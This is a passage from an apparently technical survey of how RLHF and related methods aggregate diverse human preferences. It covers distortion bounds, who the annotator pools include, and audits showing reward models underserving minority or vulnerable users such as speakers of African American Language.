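|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% | 25.0 |

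The last column applies to RLHF when nothing limits how far training can move the assistant and the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently. RLHF then chooses the answer with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable minimum, and for large *β* it is at least about *β*, twice that minimum. Borda count has infinite distortion in classical voting theory, where voters never waver, so the finite bound here depends on voters sometimes hesitating.

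The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes. For large *β*, the top-ranked model could in the worst case be about *β* times less useful to the average user than another model on the list.

### When the assistant must stay near its starting model

Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *β* when training limits how far the assistant can move from its starting model, as it usually does. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their model and has the same weakness.

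Their construction uses three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*. In a version with *β* = 5, 3% of users value *b* at 1 and the others at 0. The other 97% value *c* at 1, *a* at 0.2 and *b* at 0. The comparisons include *c* about 150 times as often as either *a* or *b*, so the scores of *a* and *b* depend mostly on how each does against *c*. Against *c*, *b* wins 3.6% of the time, thanks to the 3% who value it, and *a* wins 3.2%. Answer *b* therefore gets a higher score than *a*, although *b*'s average value is 0.03 and *a*'s is 0.19.

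This would do no harm if the assistant could give answer *c*, which has the highest score and the highest average. But suppose the starting model almost never produces *c* and the limit prevents training from making it common. That leaves *a* and *b*, and training favors *b*. Users then get less than a sixth of the achievable average. In this case a tiny minority gets the answer it prefers and everyone else is worse off, so high distortion does not always mean that a majority has overridden a minority.

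If the developer draws the two answers in a pair together instead of independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited for any *β*. These results depend on a mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and those that the starting model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues do not know how large the distortion can be when the answers come from the starting model, as they often do in practice.

### Nash learning from human feedback

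Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces one score per answer with win rates between pairs of answers. It treats training as a game between two players. Each player chooses a mixture of answers, meaning a probability for each one, that must stay near the starting model. A player's payoff is how much more often people prefer its answers to the opponent's. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures from which neither player can gain by switching.

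If one answer beats every other by majority and the limit allows it, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. If the majorities form a cycle, with *a* beating *b*, *b* beating *c* and *c* beating *a*, the equilibrium is a mixture of the three. Without the limit, the method is the same as maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Fishburn studied in 1984.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion equals the unavoidable bound. Since both players have the same options, the equilibrium mixture must win at least half the time against any permitted rival, including the mixture with the highest average utility. A win rate also cannot stray too far from the averages behind it. At *β* = 5, the amount by which the Nash mixture's win rate exceeds one half is at most

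$$1.25 \times U_{\text{Nash}} - 0.493 \times U_{\text{best}}$$

where *U* is the average utility of each mixture. The win rate is at least one half, so this expression cannot be negative, and *U*<sub>best</sub> is at most 2.53 times *U*<sub>Nash</sub>. The proof for Borda count has to use such an inequality twice, which is why its upper bound is a square. Nash learning's guarantee holds however the developer samples pairs and however tightly the limit binds.

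A better guarantee for the average does not mean a better result for atypical users. In the Pell Grant example with two answers, the answer with the grant information wins 41.5% of comparisons, so without a limit Nash learning leaves the information out, just as RLHF does. In the earlier 60/40 case, Borda count picks B, the compromise that mentions the grant, but Nash learning picks A because a majority prefers it to each of the other two answers. Low-income students then don't get the sentence about the grant that they needed.

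### Two labels from the same person

Since anonymity causes part of the problem, developers can recover something by recording which labels come from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. Ordinary DPO treats the share of people who choose an answer as if it were the choice probability of one person with average values. This is a good approximation when people are alike and a bad one when they differ a lot. The correction adds a second term:

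$$P(x \succ y) \approx \sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(m) \times V$$

Here *σ* is the Bradley–Terry formula, *σ*″ is its curvature, *m* is the average gap in value between the two answers, and *V* is the variance of that gap across people.

Standard estimation methods provably cannot recover *V* from anonymous data. Developers can estimate it if each comparison comes with a second one labelled by the same person, even for a different prompt. A model learns from these pairs how one person's choices are related, and the developer uses the model to estimate how much people differ.

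Suppose a pool of users chooses answer A over answer B two-thirds of the time. Everyone might choose A with probability 67%, or half might choose it 87% of the time and half 47%. One label from each person isn't enough to tell these cases apart. If each person judged the pair twice, with independent noise, the probability of choosing A both times would be 44.4% in the first case and 48.4% in the second. The average gap in value between A and B is 0.69 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. Ordinary DPO estimates 0.69 in both cases, while the corrected version estimates about 0.88 in the second.

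The correction is only approximate. It does not help with the two mirror-image Pell Grant populations, where people prefer the information in exactly half of its comparisons. Even if each person judges that pair twice, the statistics are identical in both populations, because the variance shows how much people differ but not which side cares more.

Shirali and colleagues can recover the best assistant for average utility, but only with much richer data. They assume that users fall into a known set of equally common types and that one person of each type labels every pair. Their method then trains only on the pairs where all types agree. If four high-income types each lose 1 from the Pell Grant information and one low-income type gains 20, each high-income annotator chooses the information 27% of the time and the low-income annotator almost always does. All five therefore occasionally agree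 on including it, but almost never agree on leaving it out. The odds that a unanimous choice includes the information are *e*^16 to 1, where 16 is the sum of everyone's gains and losses.

All five would agree on only about one pair in 190, so the method discards nearly all of the data. This waste is provably unavoidable for a broad class of methods that train the assistant directly. When there are more than three types and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, any such method that reliably finds the best assistant must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Developers can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type, but this takes more computation and storage.

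### Rankings of three or more answers

Another option is to ask each person about more answers at once. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) draws on econometrics to show that two-way comparisons are not enough to identify the hidden preferences in a population, even with unlimited users, if each user gives only a limited amount of data. Rankings of three or more answers are enough, even if they are incomplete.

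Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of two pools of people who rank three answers. In the first pool, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. In the second, half rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair of answers splits evenly in both pools, so anonymous two-way comparisons cannot distinguish the pools. A few full rankings would show that everyone in the first pool puts A in the middle, while everyone in the second puts B there.

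Collecting rankings helps only if the training method uses each ranking whole, instead of splitting it into pairs as InstructGPT's researchers did. Gölz and colleagues find that their lower bound still holds when users supply several comparisons or a ranking, as long as the method gives no more than an even share of probability to an answer that loses a majority vote against each of the others. RLHF and Nash learning both meet this condition. A method that used patterns within each person's choices might escape the bound.

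Rankings also show how strongly people prefer an answer only if those with weaker preferences choose less consistently. If everyone always ranks answers by how much they benefit, a low-income student who gains 20 units of benefit from the top answer and one who gains 0.1 submit the same ranking.

### What a high average can hide

Distortion describes the worst possible population, and most real populations are probably less extreme. Gölz and colleagues suggest a *β* of about 4.6, which means that a user picks their least preferred answer over their favourite 1% of the time. Nash learning's distortion is then 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. But that figure assumes that even the person with the most at stake errs 1% of the time. If a few users have far more to lose than the rest and therefore err less often, *β* is higher and the guarantee is weaker.

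Borda count and average utility can also differ on real opinions. Shirali and colleagues analysed a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each response, then combined the groups. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility, but "not too likely" won the Borda count despite being each group's second or third choice. A modest change in how often each response appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner. The researchers selected this question and inferred the values from a model of choice, so the result does not show how common such reversals are.

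Even a method with a perfect distortion of 1 can leave a small group badly off. Suppose one answer is worth 0.9 to 99% of users and nothing to the remaining 1%, while another is worth 0.88 to everyone. The first has the higher average, 0.891 against 0.88, so a method that maximises average utility picks it. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population.

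Comparisons give little help in finding the people who are worst off. If a person valued every answer more by the same amount, their choices would stay the same, so comparisons can reveal how much more someone values one answer than another but not how well off anyone is to begin with. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's values gives the same ranking for every set of values that fits their choices. A developer therefore can't rank answers by how they treat the worst-off user without a baseline from outside the comparisons. A weighted sum could still give vulnerable users more weight, but the researchers consider unequal weights rare and hard to justify, and a developer using them would first have to know which comparisons came from vulnerable users.

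## Surveys of who labels the data and who depends on assistants

Developers can give vulnerable users' comparisons more weight only if such users are in the annotator pool and the records identify them. Published descriptions of annotators usually cover only traits such as age, country and education, and large developers now publish little even about those. OpenAI has estimated how many people show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, but not how many of them have no other source of help.

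### The early annotator pools

Several of the researchers who first applied RLHF to language models described their annotators in some detail. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gathered the figures from five early studies, led by Bai and Ganguli at Anthropic, Ouyang and Stiennon at OpenAI, and Glaese at DeepMind. They set these beside their own dataset, PRISM:

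| Study | People with demographic data | Aged 65 or over | No university degree | Country of residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai | 28 | 0% | 17.9% | All US |
| Ouyang (InstructGPT) | 19 of 40 | 0% | 10.5% | 17% US, 22% Philippines, 22% Bangladesh, 39% elsewhere |
| Glaese | 533 | 3.0% | 0% | All UK |
| Ganguli | 115 of 324 | 1.7% | 34.8% | All US |
| Stiennon | 21 | 0% | 14.3% | 60% US |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 7.1% | 40.8% | 26% US, 23% UK, 51% elsewhere |

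Most of the early pools were small, and a few people could do much of the work. In Bai's study, the 28 people in the first row supplied more than 80% of the feedback. The figures leave out 21 of InstructGPT's 40 contractors and 209 of Ganguli's 324 annotators. About three-quarters of the InstructGPT contractors who are included were under 35. The comparison by Kirk and colleagues also covers gender, sexual orientation and ethnicity, but it has no row for health or disability.

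### PRISM's attempt at breadth

To reach a much wider range of people, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 participants for PRISM in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform where people do research tasks for pay. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They first completed a survey about themselves and how they thought an assistant should behave. Most then wrote their own prompts and rated replies from up to four language models at a time, which produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

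Participants rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so PRISM records some information about the strength of their preferences, which a simple choice between replies leaves out. The researchers caution that two people may use the slider differently. Each rating also links to the participant's profile under a pseudonym, so anyone who trains a reward model on PRISM can use some of what would be hidden context in an anonymous dataset.

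The sample is still mostly white, Western and educated, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. About 65% of participants described themselves as white, 59% had a degree and 48% lived in the UK or the US. Only 43 people (2.9%) had not finished secondary school, and 49 rated their English as basic or intermediate. The number of countries also overstates the sample's variety, because a single country can dominate a region. Of the participants born in the Middle East, 94% came from Israel.

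PRISM tests whether it matters who gives the feedback. It identifies the language model that each of several groups of participants rated highest on average, then measures how well that model suited other people. In the US sample, all-male groups tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to choose better for the whole population than representative groups of 100, but their choices left non-white participants worse off, which the overall average does not show.

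Participants in this experiment chose among finished models, so it does not show how much a reward model would change if different people had trained it. It does suggest that one assistant is unlikely to suit everyone, because even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it was one of the four on offer.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the participants two years later and asked them to talk to models about their emotional wellbeing, among other subjects. In the original study, participants were asked to talk about values, controversies or anything they liked, but not specifically about stress or their feelings. Other researchers have recruited larger pools since the original study, such as the 3,603 annotators in five countries who contributed to the Community Alignment dataset, described in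 *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

### How access and screening shape a pool

PRISM's entry rules had practical purposes, but they kept out many people whose needs might differ from the majority's. Participants had to be at least 18, be fluent in English, and have a laptop or desktop computer, because the task did not work on phones. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who lived in the country where they were born, so that expatriates would not stand in for local residents. This criterion also screened out migrants, although 12% of the final participants reported different countries of birth and residence.

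The platform limited the choice further, because all 6,584 Prolific workers in Africa who met the screening criteria lived in South Africa. A researcher can cap the number of participants from each country, as Kirk and colleagues did, but can't recruit people who have never joined the platform. Those who do join are regular internet users with the time and energy for paid tasks. The PRISM task took about 70 minutes on average, which could deter someone who is ill or caring for a relative.

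Many developers also test applicants before hiring them. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how OpenAI selected annotators who often agreed with one another. Agreement can be a sign of careful work, but a person may also disagree because they need something different.

Suppose a test has 20 comparisons and applicants pass if they agree with the majority on at least 15. An applicant who agrees with the majority 85% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, while one who agrees 70% of the time has a 42% chance. If 5% of applicants are of the second type and the rest are of the first, the second type will make up about 2.3% of the people hired. The test has much less effect on someone whose needs differ on a single subject, since most of its questions will probably be about other subjects.

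According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's early researchers, Bai and colleagues, did not filter workers by agreement and banned only a small number whose work was very poor. They mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. This approach leaves more room for dissent, though people who find writing difficult may be less likely to be chosen.

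Removing people who contradict themselves, as Ghafouri and colleagues did in their test, carries a similar risk. Someone may be inconsistent because of fatigue, illness or trouble reading long answers, and still have a strong need.

### What developers disclose now

It is hard to tell whether the annotator pools behind current assistants are broader. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents, which run up to GPT-5 in August 2025, mostly explain what kind of judgments annotators gave, with little about how developers selected and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might have affected the data. Chalkidis particularly criticizes recent work for not disclosing how developers collect human feedback.

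The wider trend is also towards less disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, and training data was one of the areas where companies revealed least. Some of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the list of companies, but most companies scored in both years lost points, including OpenAI, which lost 14, and Meta, which lost 29. The index covers far more than annotators, so a low score alone does not show that a company hides who its annotators are.

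Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and says it is still an open question who these people are. Chalkidis points out that developers also increasingly use judgments generated by AI systems. When they do, the annotators' ages and countries give an even less complete account of where an assistant's preferences came from.

Academic datasets have similar gaps. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 datasets with labels for argument quality. These are not reward model datasets, but they also depend on subjective judgments. People labelled 85 of them, at least in part, and 45 came with no information about the annotators' personal attributes. The attributes reported most often were education (25 datasets), age (18) and native language (14). The attributes that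 Romberg and colleagues found did not include disability or health. Researchers chose annotators to balance the sample on some characteristic in only five datasets, and for their consistency with experts in 18.

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the clearest figures on distressed users. It estimates the share of weekly users and the share of all messages that showed signs of three kinds of problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the user shares into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

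| Possible problem | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

For suicide, the share of users counts people whose conversations included explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. One person can show more than one kind of problem, so adding the rows would overstate the total.

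To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and measured how often such conversations occurred in real use. It warns that small changes in method can greatly affect the results because the conversations are rare. If its system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unaffected users, they would make up about a third of the 0.15%. The post gives no error rates that would let readers correct for this. The system may also miss people in crisis who do not mention it or who express it in an unfamiliar way.

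A weekly share also does not show how many people are affected over a longer period. With a constant user base, the yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and 7.8% if different people did each week. The true figure is presumably between these, but the weekly estimate cannot narrow it down.

### Heavy use is not the same as dependence

Message counts can be a poor measure of how much people depend on an assistant. Someone who sends ChatGPT a hundred messages a day about programming may have colleagues and manuals to fall back on, and so depend less on getting a good answer than someone who asks once a month whether a symptom is serious and may not be able to afford a doctor.

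OpenAI tries to separate healthy engagement from worrying reliance, which it defines to include an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This definition goes beyond message counts, but it mostly concerns emotional reliance. It would miss someone who feels no attachment to ChatGPT but uses it for legal questions because they cannot afford a lawyer.

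The message figures also suggest why an annotator might not notice a dependent user. If people with signs of emotional attachment sent an average number of messages, about one in five of their messages would show those signs. If they sent five times the average, about one in 25 would. The rest could look like anyone else's messages, so an annotator who sees only one of those would have no reason to judge the reply differently.

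PRISM's survey shows some of what people used language models for in 2023. Among the 1,253 participants who had used one, 130 had asked for medical guidance, 107 for financial guidance and 98 for relationship advice. Only 110 used a model every day. Participants chose from a list of uses and did not say whether they could have asked a professional instead, so the figures do not show whether they depended on the models.

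### Which groups appear in the evidence

The table compares the evidence from OpenAI's estimates and PRISM's survey on several groups' reliance on assistants with what is known about those groups' presence among annotators. OpenAI does not break its estimates down by age, disability, language or access to care, so they cannot show, for example, how many distressed users are teenagers or have no doctor.

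| Group | Evidence of reliance | Presence in annotator pools | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and teenagers | OpenAI gives no breakdown by age | PRISM admitted only adults | How well adults judge answers on children's behalf |
| Older people | OpenAI gives no breakdown by age | Nobody aged 65 or over in three of five early pools; 7.1% of PRISM | How many are frail, isolated or new to computers |
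| Disabled and chronically ill people | OpenAI gives no breakdown by disability or physical illness | PRISM did not ask; Romberg and colleagues' review lists no dataset that reports it | Their numbers in each pool and the conditions they have |
| People in mental distress | 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | PRISM did not ask | How many annotators have been in a similar crisis |
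| People with low literacy | PRISM did not measure literacy | 2.9% of PRISM had not finished secondary school | How many struggle to read the answers they compare |
| Second-language users | OpenAI gives no breakdown by language | 41% of PRISM were not native English speakers, but only 3.3% had basic or intermediate English | What people who cannot complete a task in English would choose |
| People without easy access to professionals | 10.4% of PRISM's users had sought medical guidance from a model | PRISM did not ask about access | How many had no other source of advice |

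Schooling is only a rough guide to literacy, as first language is to how well a person follows an English answer. Surveying the groups themselves would better measure how much they rely on assistants. But to tell whether an annotator pool represents a group, the developer would also need to have asked annotators about the same trait.

Other people can sometimes judge on behalf of an absent group. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with OpenAI's work, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the safety of the model's answers. A clinician may recognise a need that a person in crisis cannot express and that the person's own comparisons would not reveal. But when clinicians rated whether replies were desirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, much like InstructGPT's contractors. They may also know little about what it is like to rely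 on a chatbot when there is nobody else to ask.

### Why matching on age, sex and ethnicity is not enough

Kirk and colleagues matched PRISM's UK and US samples, of about 300 people each, to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Matching corrects each demographic group's share of the sample, but it does not ensure that the people recruited from a group are typical of it.

If a matched sample of 300 includes 60 people over 65, and a fifth of people that age are housebound through illness, the sample should have 12 housebound older people. If they are only a quarter as likely as others of their age to join a paid online study, it will have three or four. The number of older people would still be correct, so the researchers would not see the problem in the matched figures.

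A representative sample can also miss people because their situation is rare. If 0.15% of a population is in a suicidal crisis in a given week, a random sample of 300 has a 64% chance of including none of them. A sample of 1,500 still has about a 10% chance. One or two such people would be far too few to show how people in crisis differ from one another.

Vulnerability can come and go, as Xu and colleagues point out. Kirk and colleagues collected demographic details only once, before the conversations, so a participant's profile can't show what happened to them afterwards. They also found that group membership explained only part of the variation in what participants discussed and preferred.

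### A rare need in 100,000 comparisons

A need can remain almost invisible even if the people who have it are in the pool in the right proportion. Suppose that 1% of annotators share a need, that it matters in 1% of prompts, and that the developer assigns prompts to annotators at random. The expected number of comparisons in which a person with the need judges a relevant prompt is

$$100{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10$$

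People without the need judge the other 990 or so comparisons on relevant prompts. If 40% of them choose the answer that meets the need, adding ten unanimous votes from annotators who have the need raises that answer's share from 40% to 40.6%. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons would hardly change. The annotators who have the need also spend about 990 of their 1,000 comparisons on prompts where it makes no difference.

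Identifying the ten comparisons would help only a little. If 60% of people with the need prefer one answer, there is a 37% chance that ten independent choices will not show a majority for it. The developer would need many more comparisons to find out what the group wants, and even more if its members want different things.

The average of ten also assumes a large pool. With 40 annotators, as InstructGPT had, there is a 67% chance that none of them has a need found in 1% of the population. If one does and all annotators do an equal amount of work, that person will judge about 25 relevant prompts, and the dataset will contain one individual's view of the need.

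Randomly assigning prompts to annotators can also reduce the number of useful comparisons. In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts, so someone with a need could raise it directly. If the 1% of annotators in the example brought up their need in a tenth of their prompts, 100,000 comparisons would include 100 useful ones instead of ten. But people would have to feel able to raise the subject in a paid task, knowing that strangers may later read what they write.

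Collecting more random comparisons is impractical for the rarest situations. Suppose 0.15% of annotators were in a suicidal crisis and 0.05% of prompts showed signs of suicidal thoughts, the shares OpenAI found among users and messages. A developer who assigned prompts at random would need about 1.3 million comparisons to expect one in which a person in crisis judged a reply to such a prompt. Leaving this to chance would also be wrong, because a person in crisis might see the prompt without warning or support.

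## Audits of labelled data and trained reward models

The arithmetic on rare needs rests on assumptions about who is in the pool and how they choose, while audits use real data. Some audits compare annotators' individual labels with the single label that a developer keeps. Others compare a trained reward model's scores with the language or opinions of different groups. None of the five audits described here follows a vulnerable user's need from an annotator's judgment to an assistant's answer.

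### Disagreement at the edge of hate speech

Developers often train moderation systems on posts labelled by several people, keeping only the majority label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hateful, offensive or normal. In the test set, the crowdworkers disagreed on 950 posts. On 405 of these (42.6%), nobody chose "normal", so they agreed that the post was harmful but not on whether it was hateful. If disagreements were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels, about a third would fall between hateful and offensive, so they are moderately concentrated there.

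The crowdworkers also highlighted the words behind their choices. Among pairs in which one annotator labelled a post hateful and the other labelled it offensive, 58.2% highlighted sets of words that overlapped by at least half, and some highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that many annotators read the post in the same way but disagreed about which label it deserved. However, with only three annotators for each post and no data on their backgrounds, a lone dissenting label could still be a mistake.

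Muhumuza and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, on the same annotators' labels in three ways:

| Training labels | Accuracy where annotators agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Predictions matching a dissenting annotator | Average confidence in errors at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 29.1% | 71.0% |
| Share of annotators choosing each label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 30.8% | 64.8% |
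| Each annotator's own labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 30.7% | 49.5% |

They conclude that no later step can recover what the majority vote discards, and that developers should change how they collect labels. The accuracy figures only weakly support this, because they count the majority's label as correct, so a model that had learned the dissenters' view would score lower. The share of predictions that match a dissenting annotator is a fairer test, and it barely changed. However, the version with each annotator's own labels averages 106 annotators' predicted judgments before giving its answer, so it may discard minority views at that stage instead.

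Confidence changed much more. When the model trained on majority votes was wrong at the boundary, its average confidence was 71%, so a moderator would have little reason to check the post. All of these results concern a classifier, and Muhumuza and colleagues hypothesize that they extend to reward models.

### Safety rules that the majority vote drops

Annotators can disagree because they hold different values, the instructions are vague or somebody misunderstood the task. To tell these causes apart, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) infers the rules that annotators seem to follow from the labels they give. A rule might flag any conversation in which a user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject.

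They applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. They fitted one set of rules to each demographic group's majority vote and another to the whole pool's. Most groups had extra rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the whole pool considered safe. A model trained on the pool's majority labels would not learn these rules. The extra rules explained less of the disagreement for women, white people, graduates and Generation Z. These were the largest groups in their categories, so they had the most influence on the overall vote.

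In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators tended to label this unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less tended to label it safe. The audit does not show which label would better serve someone who cannot afford a doctor. A warning might prompt that person to seek help for a serious illness, or it might deprive them of harmless advice.

The method's rules can relabel a conversation as unsafe but never as safe, so they cannot represent a group that finds the majority too cautious. Such groups might include people who need frank information about drugs. Each group's rules also come from a majority vote within the group, which hides dissent. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that demographic identity causes the differences.

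Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. The annotators were supposed to judge the chatbot's replies, but some marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user had written. A developer who kept every dissenting label would keep these mistakes too.

### Acceptable answers that lose

*Hidden Consensus* measures how many good answers are lost when a developer keeps only the most popular one. Its final data came from 20 Malaysians of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds and covered 107 prompts about local issues. Three participants judged each prompt, and they could accept any number of the three answers shown. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two participants accepted each of two or more answers, so keeping only one would discard an answer that a majority accepted.

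For example, all three participants accepted a practical answer about using Malay in a private company. Two of them also accepted an answer that explained the tension between national identity and business norms. Recording only the most widely accepted answer would discard the second.

The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted answers in 625 of 963 ratings (65%). If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers. When the researchers counted only answers that all three participants accepted, 21.5% of prompts had more than one, compared with about 18% expected by chance. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that several answers had real merit than the percentages are.

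Picking one winner also discards one of two answers that people like equally, whereas a reward model would give them similar scores. Training might still eliminate one of them later if it strongly favoured the answer with the slightly higher score. The researchers did not train a reward model, so they could not test this.

### How reward models score African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 reward models handle it. They took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers into African American Language using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked, then measured how often each reward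 model still scored the better answer higher.

All 17 did worse on the translated text. The average drop was 4 percentage points, or about 74 more errors over the whole test. The drops ranged from 1 to 7 points, and 12 of the 17 were statistically significant.

Some of the errors could affect a user's safety. One prompt asked for help interpreting blood test results. When the answers were in mainstream English, one reward model scored an answer that explained the assistant's limits and recommended a health professional above one that eagerly offered to review the results. When the same two answers were in African American Language, it scored the eager offer higher. Another prompt asked where to have a sick dog put down. One reward model scored a supportive answer higher in mainstream English but a flat refusal higher in African American Language. Mire and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations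 and do not estimate how common such errors are.

They also compared the scores of matching texts in the two varieties. On the machine translations, every reward model gave mainstream English higher scores, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, nine reward models gave higher scores to African American Language, six favored mainstream English, and two showed no significant difference.

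The low scores for machine translations may partly reflect awkward text. In a test by the developers of one translation tool, speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of its output about 3 out of 5 on average. The human-written texts have a different weakness, since most were social media posts with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

When both the prompt and one of the possible replies were in African American Language, all 17 reward models gave a higher score to the reply in mainstream English. This may not always go against what speakers want, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot less desirable when it used the dialect than when it used standard English.

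They also found little African American Language in the datasets used to train reward models, and suggest that this partly explains the drop in accuracy. If so, averaging is not the main cause, because annotators who never saw such text made no judgments about it that a majority could outvote.

### Whose opinions the scores resemble

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with the answers that Americans in 60 demographic groups gave to 493 survey questions. Each model scored every possible answer to each question. Elle converted the scores into shares and measured how closely they matched each group's answers, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

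The match depended more on the reward model than on the group. In a similar test on PRISM, the match with participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another. But the reward models tended to rank the groups similarly on the survey questions. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked well. This doesn't fit well with a simple account in which reward models favour the privileged, because it suggests that the low-income students in the Pell Grant story should be relatively well represented. The method may explain part of the result, because a reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score produces nearly equal shares and so looks closest to the groups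 that are most evenly divided.

Elle also used BBQ, a test of stereotypes. In one question, a Christian and a Muslim flee an explosion and the Christian confesses. A reward model fails the question if it scores the answer that blames the Muslim highest. Several reward models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups.

Finally, Elle tried adding a description of the target group to the prompt, such as a sentence stating the person's sex. This had little effect (effect sizes were between 0.06 and 0.15), and the reward models usually matched a group better without the description. Describing the user in the prompt therefore does not seem to give an existing reward model the context it lacks. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may respond differently.

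### From group differences to unmet needs

A reward model can match a group's opinions and still fail its vulnerable members. For example, it could reproduce low-income people's views on all the subjects in Elle's survey questions, such as science, politics and personal relationships, while giving a low score to an answer that explains the Pell Grant. A reward model could also fail to match someone's unpopular political opinions and still favour the medical advice they need, since they may need the same advice as everyone else.

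Vulnerable people also belong to every demographic group. A person in a suicidal crisis may be a white graduate whose group dominates the majority vote in DICES, and most people who speak African American Language are not in crisis. If a reward model failed only the few members of these large groups who were at serious risk, the group averages would hardly change.

The disability result on BBQ comes closer to covering a group with distinctive needs, but it measures whether a reward model favours stereotypes about disabled people, not whether it rewards answers that disabled people could use. HateXplain and DICES record what annotators consider hateful or unsafe, which may have little to do with what those annotators need from an assistant.

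The dialect audit is the most directly connected to harm, because choosing the worse of two answers about a blood test could affect someone's health. But Mire and colleagues assumed that the better answer in mainstream English was still better after translation into the dialect, and they did not ask its speakers which answer would help them.

### What the base model contributes

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, and that starting point affects its scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while Gemma-based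 models did the same for words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations.

To isolate the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A gap between Alibaba's Qwen and the other two remained even after 100,000. Before any preference training, the original Llama and Gemma language models already showed the same differences in the probabilities they gave to these words.

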